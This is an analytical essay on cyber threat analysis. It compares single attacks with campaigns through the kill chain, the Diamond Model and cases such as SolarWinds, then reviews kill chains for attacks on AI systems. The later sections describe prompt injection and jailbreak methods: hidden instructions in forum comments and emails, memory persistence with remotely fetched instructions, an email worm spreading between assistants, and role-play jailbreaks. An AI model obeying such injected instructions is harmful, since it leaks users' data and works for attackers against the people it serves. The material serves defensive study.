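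Most of the other traces are better evidence of which model was used than of who used it. Arctic Wolf found the same features of style and structure in malware from state-sponsored groups and ordinary criminals who used the same AI tools. An analyst who treats these features as personal habits will link unrelated attackers. The company could connect only 1.4% of the files with known groups, but most of the files seem to have come from unknown or less skilled authors whom nobody was tracking before, so the low figure doesn't show that AI prevented linking.

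Scholes (2026), writing for the security company Expel in *AI malware*, argues that AI-generated malware is still detectable and that attackers without expertise get poor results from it. Several of Arctic Wolf's samples fit this description, crashing immediately because they tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. The argument is less reassuring about a skilled group like GTG-20006, which had automated the repairs.

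AI can also make attackers repeat themselves more. GTG-50020, another group in Anthropic's 2026 report, found a way into an AI company and then tried it, with small changes, on about 30 others in roughly four days, all from the same infrastructure. That is more than seven attempts a day, so the victims would soon have had the three attempts Cloppert looked for, if they told each other about them.

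If hashes and addresses become less useful, analysts have to rely more on methods and goals. Anthropic did this with several criminal groups that it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The groups used different tools and workflows, but Anthropic concluded from their approach and objectives that they were part of the same operation. Attackers have difficulty disguising such links, but analysts can easily get them wrong because methods are becoming more alike. Anthropic's report describes spies, thieves and a political activist who worked in similar ways despite having no connection to each other, and some of the attackers had downloaded the same public attack framework. Anthropic also says that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates who is behind it.

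The emails of March 2009 show how defenders could lose the evidence that links attacks. With a system like GTG-20006's, the attackers could have replaced the encryption, the backdoor and the servers before 23 March. The last email would then have shared only a general method with the others, and Hutchins and colleagues call that method a common APT tactic. The team would have had little reason to examine the slideshow about celebrities in that email closely.

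But the attackers could also have changed some of those things easily in 2009. Switching IP addresses would have taken almost no effort, yet they connected from the same one on 4 and 23 March. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that adversaries repeat themselves out of convenience, preference or ignorance, and making malware easier to produce doesn't necessarily remove any of these reasons. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products recognised a file, but not whether an analyst could link it to an earlier attack. A hash or server address alone is now a poor key indicator for groups that automate their tools. None of these reports measures how many links analysts are missing as a result.

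## How a campaign's goals differ from those of a single attack

The objective of an attack is what the intruder sets out to do in the last phase of the kill chain, such as stealing a list of passwords. The purpose of a campaign is the reason for making all of its attacks. The intruder may want the passwords in order to read a ministry's email, for example, or to sell them to somebody who will. A company that has seen only one of the attacks may be unable to work out the campaign's purpose.

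Hutchins and colleagues allow for this difference, since they say that an intruder in the last phase may want only a machine from which to reach others. But they say campaign analysts should first learn how the intruders operate. Understanding what the intruders want is "another core objective", which analysts pursue by tracking the targets over time and examining any data the intruders take. The company can then decide which people, networks and technologies to protect most closely.

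This order suits a defender because intruders reveal their methods even when they fail, and a firewall rule works whatever the motive behind the traffic. The Lockheed Martin team blocked the email of 23 March 2009 without knowing what its sender wanted. Intent matters when a company can't protect everything equally well and has to guess where the adversary will try next.

### The Diamond Model

The Diamond Model, which Caltagirone and colleagues published in 2013, gives analysts one notation for single attacks and for groups of them. Its basic unit is the event, a single step by an adversary. Every event has four features:

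- The adversary is the person or organisation responsible.
- The capability is the tool or technique, from guessing passwords by hand to the most advanced malware.
- The infrastructure is whatever the adversary uses to deliver the capability or control it, such as a server, an email account or a USB drive.
- The victim is the target, which may be an organisation, a person or a machine.

Analysts draw these features as the corners of a diamond, with lines between the related ones, and use what they know about one corner to investigate another. For example, a company finds malware on a computer, takes it apart and finds the domain of a C2 server. The analysts look up the domain's IP address, search the firewall logs for it and discover other infected computers. The address's registration details may also give them a clue to the adversary's identity.

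Analysts also record the event's time, phase and result, among other details, and give each entry a confidence level. The entry for the adversary often stays empty. When analysts can fill it in, Caltagirone and colleagues advise distinguishing the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. These may be the same person, but one customer can direct several operators against the same victim. An analyst who has identified the operator may therefore still not know the attack's purpose.

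Caltagirone and colleagues place intent outside the model's four features, in an extended version that treats it as part of the relationship between adversary and victim. They compare the adversary to a consumer and the victim to a producer who unwittingly supplies something the adversary needs, such as money, trade secrets, computing power or publicity. Analysts have to infer this need, whereas they can observe a server or a piece of malware.

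### When one attack supplies the next

Analysts join events into an activity thread, which covers the steps of one adversary against one victim. A thread is a directed graph, AT = (V, A), in which V is the set of events and A is the set of arrows, or arcs, between them. An arc runs from event x to event y only if x directly preceded y and the adversary succeeded at y because of x. Each arc has four labels:

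- how confident the analysts are that x led to y
- whether y requires this path (AND) or the adversary had an alternative (OR)
- whether the arc rests on evidence or is a hypothesis
- what x provides that y needs, such as an address or a password

Caltagirone and colleagues illustrate this with two invented companies, Gadgets Inc. and Interesting Research Inc. The adversary finds Gadgets through a web search, then finds its network administrators' email addresses in online forums. It emails them a malicious attachment, which one administrator opens. The malware contacts a control server and has a second address to try if the first doesn't respond. On the adversary's command, the administrator's computer becomes a proxy, relaying the adversary's internet traffic so that it appears to come from that computer.

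The adversary uses this proxy to search the web for "most important research ever" and finds a company called Interesting Research. The adversary then emails the same malware to the company's chief research officer from the administrator's computer and email address.

The proxy is the last phase of the attack on Gadgets, but it supports the reconnaissance for the attack on Interesting Research. If Gadgets's analysts looked only at their own company, they would find no stolen designs and might conclude that the adversary had failed or had wanted only a relay. In the second attack, the same computer is part of the adversary's infrastructure, which is why Caltagirone and colleagues warn that the apparent target may not be the real victim. Even with both threads, analysts can't be sure of the adversary's purpose. The search suggests an interest in valuable research, but the account ends with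 the delivery of the second email, before the adversary takes anything.

The labels on the arcs help analysts find what they have missed. The adversary needed the research officer's email address and role, and neither the proxy nor the web search supplied them. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical event, in which the adversary reads the administrator's contact list, and give its arcs low confidence. The analysts can test this by checking the computer's logs. The labels also show defenders that the two control addresses are alternatives, so blocking one would not have cut the adversary off.

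In vertical correlation, analysts fill gaps and establish causes within one thread. In horizontal correlation, they link events in different threads and use what they know about one victim to fill gaps in another's thread. Interesting Research can't discover from its own records how the adversary found its research officer, but Gadgets may be able to. The two companies would have to share their evidence, though, and a company has little reason to look for a second victim if it thinks its own case is closed.

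### Groups formed by similarity

Analysts can also put events and threads into an activity group because they resemble each other, whether or not one caused another. They first choose a question, then the features that bear on it. Caltagirone and colleagues write the procedure as a function:

AGC(PR, FV, ET) → AGS

PR is the question, FV is the list of weighted features, ET is the set of all recorded events and threads, and AGS is the resulting set of groups. In one example, the question is which activity probably comes from the same adversary, and the features are an IP address, a file hash and a three-step process. The function sorts 17 events and threads into three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped.

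The process is useful because an adversary may keep its habits when it changes its tools. From the attack on Gadgets, analysts could extract a sequence: a search for network administrators, then a malicious attachment and a particular exploit, then a certain kind of web request. They could then look for the same order of steps elsewhere, even if other steps came in between.

An activity group is not necessarily a campaign, because the features analysts group by depend on their question. Analysts who want to know which weakness attackers are most likely to exploit might group victims with the same unpatched program, even if unrelated people attacked them. Portland State University simplifies this for students by describing a campaign as a group of threads that share an adversary or infrastructure.

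Causal links are usually better evidence of an adversary's purpose than similarities are. The two emails in the example carry the same malware, which suggests that a single adversary was behind both, but that adversary might have wanted something from each company. Only the arcs between the threads show that the adversary attacked Gadgets to reach Interesting Research.

Caltagirone and colleagues also allow analysts to combine activity groups into families. A crime boss might pay for several operations that use different people, tools and servers. These operations would look unrelated in the technical evidence, so analysts would have to connect them through the money or the orders. When one customer has several operators, analysts are most likely to see the purpose by looking at the whole family.

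### What victims, stolen data and timing reveal

Analysts usually infer goals from the choice of victims, the data that intruders take and the timing of the attacks.

Caltagirone and colleagues suggest asking what the victims have in common and who would need what they have. If an adversary attacks five makers of ship engines, analysts can reasonably suspect that it is interested in ship engines. But the victims may instead share a weakness, such as the same faulty program, or be stepping stones like Gadgets. The inference is stronger if the adversary uses several unrelated ways to reach the same kind of victim, or comes back after defenders have removed it.

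Stolen data is more direct evidence of an intruder's goals. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied an intruder it calls ToyMaker, which broke into valuable targets, including critical infrastructure. ToyMaker stole login details but did not look for important documents. Talos concluded that it probably wanted money, since logins are easy to sell, and ToyMaker did pass its access to ransomware groups. Without that later handover, the theft would have been much weaker evidence of a financial motive, because a spy may also begin by stealing logins. Other intruders copy everything within reach and sort it afterwards, so the stolen files reflect what was available as much as what they wanted.

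Timing can connect attacks to events outside the network. Caltagirone and colleagues mention a researcher who linked intrusions on his own network to the Gulf War of 1990–91, and others who linked attacks on Georgia in 2008 to the politics of the time. They also warn that correlation is not causation. If a relevant political dispute is in the news for 26 weeks of the year, an attack at a random time has an even chance of coinciding with one.

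The pace of an attack may also hint at its motive. According to Talos, intruders who sell access tend to move quickly because the access loses value, while those who work for a state may wait for orders. In one case in Israel, more than a year passed between the first intrusion and the handover to another group. But a seller who can't find a buyer also waits. Talos says that any one of these signs may not be enough to confirm a motive.

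Combining all three helps, although each depends on which victims the analysts know about. A security company that works mainly for governments will see mainly government victims, so it may overestimate an adversary's interest in politics.

The attempts of March 2009 left little evidence of what the attackers wanted. The defenders stopped all three before the last phase, so there was no stolen data to examine. Two of the lures, the nomination form and the missile defence conference, were about aerospace, but the third promised pictures of celebrities. A lure is evidence of what the attackers expected people to open, so anyone who wanted to break into Lockheed Martin, even to steal its payroll, might have written about aerospace.

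The recipients are a better clue, because the five people who received the first email had been targets before. The team knew what these people worked on, but withheld their names from the published account and drew no conclusion in it about what the adversary wanted.

Good defences therefore make intent harder to infer. When a team blocks an email, it can still study the attachment, but it doesn't see which files the intruder would have searched for. Defenders can recover some of this evidence with a honeypot, a decoy system that Hutchins and colleagues list as a way to deceive intruders in the last phase. What intruders look for there suggests what they want, as long as they believe the system is real.

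### C0015: one victim in five days

Several cases in MITRE ATT&CK's campaign list test the distinction between a campaign and a single attack, including the five-day ransomware intrusion in *C0015* (2022).

The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021) describes an attack on a company in which the operators were typing commands and exploring the network within two hours of the first infection. They copied data to a cloud storage service, examined the backup server on the second day and copied more data on the fourth. On the fifth day they used the backup server to encrypt most of the computers on the company's Windows network, and left ransom notes.

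The kill chain is enough to describe all this. The last phase included both theft and encryption, and the objective is clear from the notes. The copying command selected files by age, taking those from the previous two years, so we can infer little from the stolen data about whether the attackers were interested in a particular subject.

The attack may well have been part of a campaign. The DFIR Report thinks a wider phishing campaign probably delivered the malware, but its evidence comes from a single victim. The DFIR Report's *BazarLoader to Conti Ransomware in 32 Hours* (2021) describes a similar intrusion from July. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the same people were responsible, because the Conti playbook had circulated widely. The August attacker apparently copied a command from the playbook and left "ip" where a computer's address should have gone.

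A true campaign with the same ransomware followed that winter. HotHardware's *Conti Ransomware Campaign Blitz Hits Over 40 Companies In 5 Weeks* reports that the security firm Group-IB found that Conti's operators attacked more than 40 companies between 17 November and 20 December 2021. More of the victims were in the United States than in any other country, and operators in different time zones kept the work going for 14 hours a day. No single victim could have learned this from the attack on its own systems. But the campaign presumably had the same purpose as each attack, which was to collect a ransom. In extortion cases, campaign analysis therefore adds more to analysts' knowledge of the adversary's capacity and choice of victims than to their knowledge of its motive.

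### C0017: known thefts, unknown purpose

The C0017 campaign left plenty of evidence at several victims, but there is no agreement on its purpose. *Does This Look Infected?* (Brown, Ta and colleagues, 2022) attributes the break-ins at American state governments to APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group.

In three of Mandiant's investigations, APT41 had exploited a zero-day in USAHerds, a program that 18 states used to manage animal health. The Washington Times (2022) reports Ta's explanation that the hackers used the flaw to get a foothold and that the program's data was not the objective. This fits the other evidence, because APT41 also got into state networks through flaws in other programs, including Log4j, a widely used logging tool that it began to exploit within hours of a public warning. Analysts who had seen only the USAHerds cases might have suspected that the group was interested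 in livestock disease.

The group was clearly persistent. Two weeks after Mandiant removed it from one network, it returned through a different flaw. In February 2022 it compromised two earlier victims again. The South China Morning Post quotes Brown as saying that "they keep coming back for whatever they want", and little more was known about the group's purpose.

Analysts know that APT41's actions in the last phase of the kill chain included stealing personal information. Brown and colleagues consider the victims and the data consistent with espionage, but APT41 also has a history of hacking for its members' profit. Either a spy agency or a fraudster could use the records. In the Diamond Model's terms, the operator is known, but the customer could be the Chinese state or the operators themselves.

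MITRE ATT&CK's *C0017* (2022), last revised in April 2025, still gives the campaign's goals as unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of American state governments' networks* (2022) lists the same incident as espionage. That may be right, but anyone who counts espionage cases from such a list will include this one as though its goals were known.

C0017 supports Hutchins and colleagues' decision to put methods before intent. Mandiant could tell state governments which flaws to fix and which malware to look for without establishing the attackers' motive. Knowing the motive would have helped the governments decide what to do about the stolen records, such as whether to prepare for fraud against the people named in them.

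### SolarWinds: thousands of victims, few targets

In the SolarWinds compromise, APT29 inserted malicious code into Orion while the American company SolarWinds was building the program. Customers then installed the code as part of a normal update. MITRE cites the US government's assessment that this affected about 18,000 customers, but that APT29 then acted inside the systems of far fewer.

The objective of the attack on SolarWinds was to alter its software. That alteration was the delivery phase of the attacks on its customers, so completing one attack began thousands of others, much as it did with Gadgets on a smaller scale. According to a case study from the Idaho National Laboratory (CyOTE, 2025), the attackers used the first backdoor, SUNBURST, to install further malware only on targets of interest.

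The kill chain therefore stopped early at most customers. An analyst who saw only the unfinished chain at one company might have credited its defences, when the attackers may have had no interest in that company. The customers that APT29 pursued further are much better evidence of its goals than the full list of victims, which mainly shows who used Orion.

The attackers made the phases hard to connect even within one victim. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Microsoft found they kept SUNBURST as separate as possible from the tools they installed later. A company that discovered one of those tools would not easily have traced it back to the Orion update. Comparing several victims could have helped, since many of them used Orion. But according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the update was only one of the ways in, so a search limited to Orion would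 have missed part of the campaign.

Even the length of the SolarWinds operation depends on the level of analysis. CyOTE says the supply chain compromise lasted nine months. Y-Security's *C0024 SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), a copy of MITRE's entry, dates the whole campaign from August 2019 to January 2021, about 17 months.

Recorded Future (2020), a threat intelligence company, looked for signs of motive in the campaign's victims, timing and techniques, without trying to prove who was responsible. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Espionage is therefore the most likely purpose, which is consistent with the many government and technology victims, but we can't tell from the attribution what the service wanted from any particular victim.

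### When several groups share an attack

Each attack described so far has had one adversary with one set of goals. Talos reports that attackers increasingly divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access. It distinguishes between groups that break in for money, groups that break in for a state, and opportunists who may do both. For example, Talos describes ShroudedSnooper as breaking into networks for the Iranian government and then handing access to other Iranian groups, which may steal data, demand a ransom or destroy files.

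A victim may see one continuous intrusion that served two purposes. Talos mentions the possibility that spies give their access to a ransomware group, hoping the later damage will hide what they did. The victim would find encrypted files and a demand for money, and would probably conclude that money was the only motive. The ransomware group might not know about the spies either.

In *Defining a new methodology for modeling and tracking compartmentalized threats*, a companion post for Cisco Talos, Malhotra, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that the Diamond Model can mislead analysts in such cases. In their example, a thief buys malware from a developer, pays a distributor to spread it, and sells the resulting access to a ransomware group. The distributor also spreads malware for other customers from the same servers. An analyst who starts from one of those servers could attribute all of that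 malware and all of its victims to the thief, even though the choice of victims would reflect the distributor's reach rather than the thief's goals.

They propose giving each party its own diamond and labelling the connections between them, with terms such as "purchased from", "handover from" and "leaked from". The original model can already represent a handover. A thread covers one adversary and one victim, so a new adversary starts a new thread, and an arc can record that the earlier thread provided the access. The new labels are still useful because they add the kind of relationship, which may range from nothing more than a sale between an access seller and a ransomware group to a shared purpose between two units of the same intelligence service.

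Noticing the handover is harder. A long pause followed by new tools may indicate one, but the same people can also take a break and change their tools. Malhotra and colleagues accept that such signs are not proof. They apply their method to ToyMaker, whose access the Cactus ransomware group used. Because analysts already knew about that handover, the case can't show how often they would miss one.

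Defenders who mistake the two groups for one may expect the extortionists to return with the seller's tools. They may also remove the seller's backdoor and close the case without looking for the extortionists, who could already have another way in.

### The two levels compared

An investigation can move between the levels several times, for instance when a clue from one victim explains an intrusion at another. The main differences are these:

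| | Single attack | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One attempt by an adversary against one target, divided into phases | A set of attacks linked by evidence, targets or goals |
| Time span | Usually minutes to months | Usually weeks to years |
| Evidence | Files, logs and network traffic from one victim | Recurring indicators and methods, choice of victims, stolen data and timing |
| Question | How did the intruder get this far, and what could have stopped it? | How does the adversary work, what does it want, and where will it try next? |
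| Defensive use | Block or remove the intruder and fix the phase where defences failed | Decide what to protect first, prepare for the next attempt and warn other likely victims |
| Typical error | Mistaking the last thing the intruder did for the adversary's purpose | Linking unrelated attacks, or inferring a purpose from victims who share only a weakness |

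## Kill chains proposed for attacks on machine learning

The 2011 kill chain assumes that an intruder gets malware into a network, which many attacks on models don't require. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed separate kill chains for machine learning systems. An early one, from 2017, covers attacks on classifiers. Most of the others have appeared since September 2025 and cover attacks on language models and agents. The proposals differ in which phases they include and in whether they put reconnaissance before or after entry.

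### Poisoning in place of installation

Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, wrote about the models that security teams use to separate malicious network traffic from normal traffic. Nguyen kept the seven names from the Lockheed Martin paper but changed what most of them mean:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out what kind of model the defenders use, perhaps from an insider or a similar open-source product.
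2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a small set of test inputs, or probes, and software that adjusts them as the model changes.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the first probes, aimed at borderline cases. The defenders' analysts may react by making the model more lenient.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses the answers to further probes to build a copy of the model, then studies the copy to predict how the original will behave.
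5. Installation: the attacker poisons the original model so that it will let later attacks through.
6. Command and control: the attacker sets up a hidden channel inside the network, as in an ordinary intrusion.
7. Actions: the attacker pursues the real objective.

Using "installation" to describe model poisoning is partly reasonable, because a backdoor and a poisoned model both give an attacker a lasting advantage after a single effort. But a backdoor is usually a separate file that analysts can find and hash, whereas poisoning changes what the defenders' own model has learned.

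The chain also describes only one kind of attack. Its last two phases are those of an ordinary intrusion, so the model is something the attacker must get past to reach the target. An attacker could poison a model without copying it first, or evade it without poisoning it.

Nguyen was worried about the number of queries needed to copy a model. In earlier experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, copying a very simple model took 41 queries on average, but copying a small neural network exactly took 54,100, which defenders would probably notice. Nguyen suggested that an attacker could use far fewer by accepting a copy that was right about 90% of the time.

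For the demonstration, Nguyen trained a classifier on IBM's public image recognition service with 50 pictures of domestic cats, which stood for normal network traffic, and 50 of lionesses, which stood for attacks. An imaginary attacker then sent it six new pictures of each animal, recorded the labels and confidence scores, and used them to build a second model. The attacker could try pictures of bobcats, cheetahs and tigers on this second model before risking them on the original classifier.

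The aim was to find pictures that the first model would score at about 50%. If the attacker sent enough of them, the analysts might adjust the model to accept them, and the attacker could repeat the process until a real attack got through. Nguyen describes this poisoning step but reports no success rate, so the demonstration illustrates only the first four phases, and the fifth, the most original one, remains a proposal. The copying step was also easier than usual because both models ran on the same IBM service.

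### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE has kept a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems since 2020. It is called ATLAS and, like ATT&CK, is organised into tactics and techniques. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. The attacker may know everything about its internals, query it through a public interface, use a product that contains it, or have access to the place its data comes from, such as a camera's surroundings. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls the level of access the central variable in these attacks, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can do much more than one who can only query it.

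AI Attack Staging covers preparation. The attacker may train a substitute model to practise on, craft inputs that cause the target model to make errors, or poison the target. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders have little chance of interfering. Defenders have the same difficulty with weaponization in the original kill chain.

Like ATT&CK, ATLAS is a catalogue, not a kill chain, and one action can appear under more than one tactic. MITRE mentions poisoning under AI Attack Staging, as a way to prepare an attack, and under Persistence, as a way to keep a foothold. Both descriptions can be correct, and an analyst has to decide which fits a particular case.

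Each technique also has a label for the strength of its evidence, which makes it harder to mistake a laboratory result for a common attack. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, and the higher levels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". For example, collecting a target's public models and data is Realized, while studying its conference papers is only Feasible.

The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 MITRE listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By May 2026, according to CyberDefenders, it had about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes monthly updates and has added more than 20 case studies with the help of banks, software companies and other partners.

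Some criticism of ATLAS is therefore out of date. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a competing framework, found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks through images and sound, and multi-agent systems. Three months later, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) listed coverage of attacks that exploit trust between agents as one of ATLAS's strengths.

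Cisco's other objection, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't look ahead, still applies. This reliance also has an advantage, since including imagined attacks would make the list longer but harder to check. However, an attack's absence from ATLAS is weak evidence that nobody can carry it out.

The division between MITRE's two catalogues is also becoming less clear. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK, so an analyst may have to check both catalogues.

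### NVIDIA's AI kill chain

In September 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA published a kill chain for applications built on AI models. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* tells defenders to assume that prompt injection will happen and to plan for what follows. It has five phases:

1. Recon: the attacker probes the application to learn how outside data reaches the model, which tools the model can use and where the filters are.
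2. Poison: the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it.
3. Hijack: the model processes the input and begins to serve the attacker.
4. Persist: the malicious input survives in the conversation, the application's memory or a shared database.
5. Impact: the model's output causes something to happen, such as a payment or a leak of data.

Attacks on agents can also return to earlier stages. The attacker may use a hijacked agent to poison more data, change the agent's goals or make it fetch new instructions. NVIDIA calls this "iterate/pivot" and includes command and control in it.

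NVIDIA's "poison" phase is very broad and includes prompt injection, tainted training data, altered images, and stickers that confuse a self-driving car. These attacks need different defences. A sticker affects a car that drives past it but doesn't change the model, while tainted training data can affect everyone who uses the model.

NVIDIA illustrates the chain with a hypothetical company application that answers questions from a database of documents. The attacker discovers that the application also collects comments from a public forum, and posts one with hidden instructions. Later, an employee asks about a related topic, and the application retrieves the comment together with confidential documents. The model follows the instructions and hides the documents' contents in a web link. When the employee's browser loads the answer, it sends the data to the attacker.

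NVIDIA then goes through the phases and suggests where the company could have stopped the attack. The company could have cleaned the forum comments before storing them, processed public and confidential documents separately, or removed web addresses from the model's answers. Any one of these measures might have been enough. This phase-by-phase analysis is the closest counterpart to the course-of-action matrix of Hutchins and colleagues.

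The example also shows a problem with the order of the phases. NVIDIA places persistence after the hijack, but here the attacker achieved it by posting the comment, before the model had read anything. NVIDIA acknowledges that persistence was automatic in this case. The framework is best read as advice from people who test such systems, since NVIDIA offers no real cases or measurements. The products it recommends include some of NVIDIA's own.

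### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, go further and describe attacks on language model applications as a new class of malware, which they call promptware. The term covers any input, including an image or a recording, that exploits a model in order to do harm with the application's own permissions. Their first version had five phases and treated command and control as an advanced form of persistence. A revised version, with Elad Feldman as a fourth author, has seven, and applies them to 36 incidents and studies:

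| Phase | What the attacker achieves | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the attacker's instructions | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it should refuse to do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions | 2 |
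| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or causes other harm | 36 |

The attacker gains initial access through prompt injection, either by typing the instructions directly or by planting them in an email, document or web page that the application will read. Nassi and colleagues argue that filters can catch known attacks but can't block all prompt injection, because the weakness comes from how models process text.

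Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. For example, an attacker might ask it to play a character who has no rules. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from privilege escalation on an ordinary computer. Here "privilege" refers to which of its existing abilities the model will use.

In reconnaissance, the injected instructions make the model find and report which files, tools and connected services are available. This step has to come after entry because the attacker uses the model to carry it out. It is most useful when the attacker plants instructions on a web page without knowing which application will read them, because the instructions can make the model's next actions depend on what it finds.

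The promptware chain has no phase for the research attackers do beforehand. Its reconnaissance phase is closer to what ATT&CK calls discovery. Nassi and colleagues explain that many attackers do not need reconnaissance from inside because they design their instructions for one particular application and plan every step in advance. To do that, they must already have studied the application.

Persistence takes two forms. Instructions in an old email or shared document have no effect until the application retrieves it for a later question. The model reads instructions in the application's long-term memory again in every conversation, but it may not follow them, so Nassi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that this second form guarantees reactivation.

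Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. The stored instructions tell the model to check a page that the attacker can edit, so the attacker can give the model new instructions without attacking it again.

In lateral movement, the attack may spread from one agent to another, from an assistant to other programs on the same device, or from one person's assistant to somebody else's. Actions on objective range from stealing data to opening the windows of a smart home. If the attacker gets the application to run code, an ordinary kill chain can start from there.

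Most of these phases are optional. Nassi and colleagues explicitly describe both reconnaissance and command and control as optional, and consider persistence necessary only for command and control. An attacker can skip privilege escalation by asking for something the model would do anyway. Only the first and last phases occur in all 36 cases, so the defender has few points that every attack must pass through.

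Two of the cases show how the phases can fit together. In the first, Nassi and other researchers built a worm called Morris II, which spread through AI email assistants. An infected email stayed in the recipient's mailbox. When the recipient later asked the assistant to draft a message, the assistant retrieved the email for background, followed its instructions, and put private data and a copy of the instructions into the new message. The next recipient's assistant could then do the same. The attack has five phases, which don't include reconnaissance or command and control.

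In the second, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions on a web page, and ChatGPT stored them in its memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT looked for new instructions on a page that Rehberger controlled. This attack also has five phases, but command and control replaces lateral movement.

### What the 36 cases show

The cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. None has more than five phases:

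| Period | Cases | Four or more phases | Five phases | Average number of phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 9 | 3.8 |

The paper's text lists 15 attacks with four or more phases, but that figure covers only the 21 cases from 2025 and 2026. Across all the paper's cases, there are 22 such attacks. The text also lists two attacks with five phases in 2024, while the paper's tables show three.

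Only two cases have command and control through prompts alone. One is Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory. The other, called Reprompt, made Microsoft Copilot fetch a series of new instructions from the attacker's server.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the kill chain. But most of the increase came between 2023, which has only three cases, and 2024. After that, the average number of phases per attack rose only from 3.75 to 3.95, and the share of attacks with five phases from 25% to 29%. With so few cases, one or two different choices about what to include could have produced a change of that size.

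Changes in the products probably explain part of the rise. An attacker can't store instructions in an application that has no memory, and an attack can't spread through one that can't send messages. Nassi and colleagues point out that the targets changed from chatbots to assistants that control other programs and can run code. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involve programming assistants.

Researchers' interests are another likely cause. Most of the cases are demonstrations, and a demonstration gets more attention if it shows something new. By 2025 another three-phase attack on a chatbot would have been hard to publish, whereas the first worm or the first remote-controlled assistant was new enough to attract attention. A few people also produced many of the cases. Rehberger produced 12 of the 36, and Nassi co-authored three. Nassi's three all have five phases, and one of them is the only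 case with reconnaissance.

The phase counts also depend on what the coding scheme treats as persistence. An attack by email usually counts as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox, even if the attacker does nothing more. The attack on ChatGPT's search tool doesn't count as persistent, although it used a malicious web page, which may also stay online for months. If instructions waiting in stored emails and documents didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks with four or more phases would fall from 22 to 17.

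Reprompt is a borderline case too. Nassi and colleagues define persistence as survival across sessions, but Reprompt lasted only one session. Their model doesn't allow command and control without persistence, so they had to count Reprompt as persistent to count it as command and control.

Other coding decisions make attacks look shorter. In two cases, Rehberger used prompt injection to make an agent run ordinary malware, which then connected to a control server. Nassi and colleagues count neither persistence nor command and control in these cases, because both happened outside the prompts. This fits their definition of promptware, but a defender with a compromised computer would still have to deal with both. Counting them would give each attack five phases instead of three.

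The cases are therefore good evidence that researchers could build longer attacks once applications had memory and tools, but much weaker evidence of a trend among attackers, because they are not a sample of what attackers do.

Nassi and colleagues also examined which defences are available for each phase. Most research has gone into stopping prompt injection and jailbreaking. They found three kinds of defence for command and control, three for lateral movement, seven for actions on objective and none for reconnaissance. They found that the strongest preventive measures make applications considerably less useful. If injection can't be stopped reliably, as they believe, the later phases deserve more attention.

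### Objections to the malware analogy

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) make their strongest comparisons in a shorter article for a general audience, published in Lawfare under the same title. They write that prompt injection begins an operation that "mirrors traditional malware campaigns such as Stuxnet or NotPetya". Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges and NotPetya crippled companies around the world. None of the 36 cases comes close to either in scale. They acknowledge that their two main examples, the email worm and an attack through a calendar invitation, included neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

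The word "campaign" is also misleading, because Schneier and colleagues use it for a single attack with several steps, not for a set of linked attacks.

Privilege escalation has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) argues that people use the term both when an attacker overcomes the model's refusal and when an attacker misuses permissions that the application already has. In the second case, the model may have no reason to refuse.

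McHugh's example of the second is EchoLeak, in which a malicious email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data it was allowed to read. Nassi and colleagues count this as privilege escalation, although the attacker gained no new permissions and didn't need to overcome a refusal. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little against a request that looks harmless. Limiting what Copilot could read or send would have helped more.

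Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, raise a related problem with treating injection and jailbreaking as successive phases. They define a prompt injection as overriding instructions from the application or its user, and a jailbreak as defeating the model's safety training. Either can happen without the other. Making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor, for example, is an injection that involves no jailbreak. If a model has no other instructions, someone who persuades it to produce forbidden text has jailbroken it without an injection.

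Nassi and colleagues would reply that they are describing functions within one attack, and that the two often occur together. That is a fair defence for an email attack, in which the attacker must first get the model to read the instructions and then overcome its refusal. It works less well for ArtPrompt, one of their 36 cases, in which a user disguises a forbidden request as a picture made of text characters. They count three phases in ArtPrompt, but the user may simply have made one request that the model should have refused.

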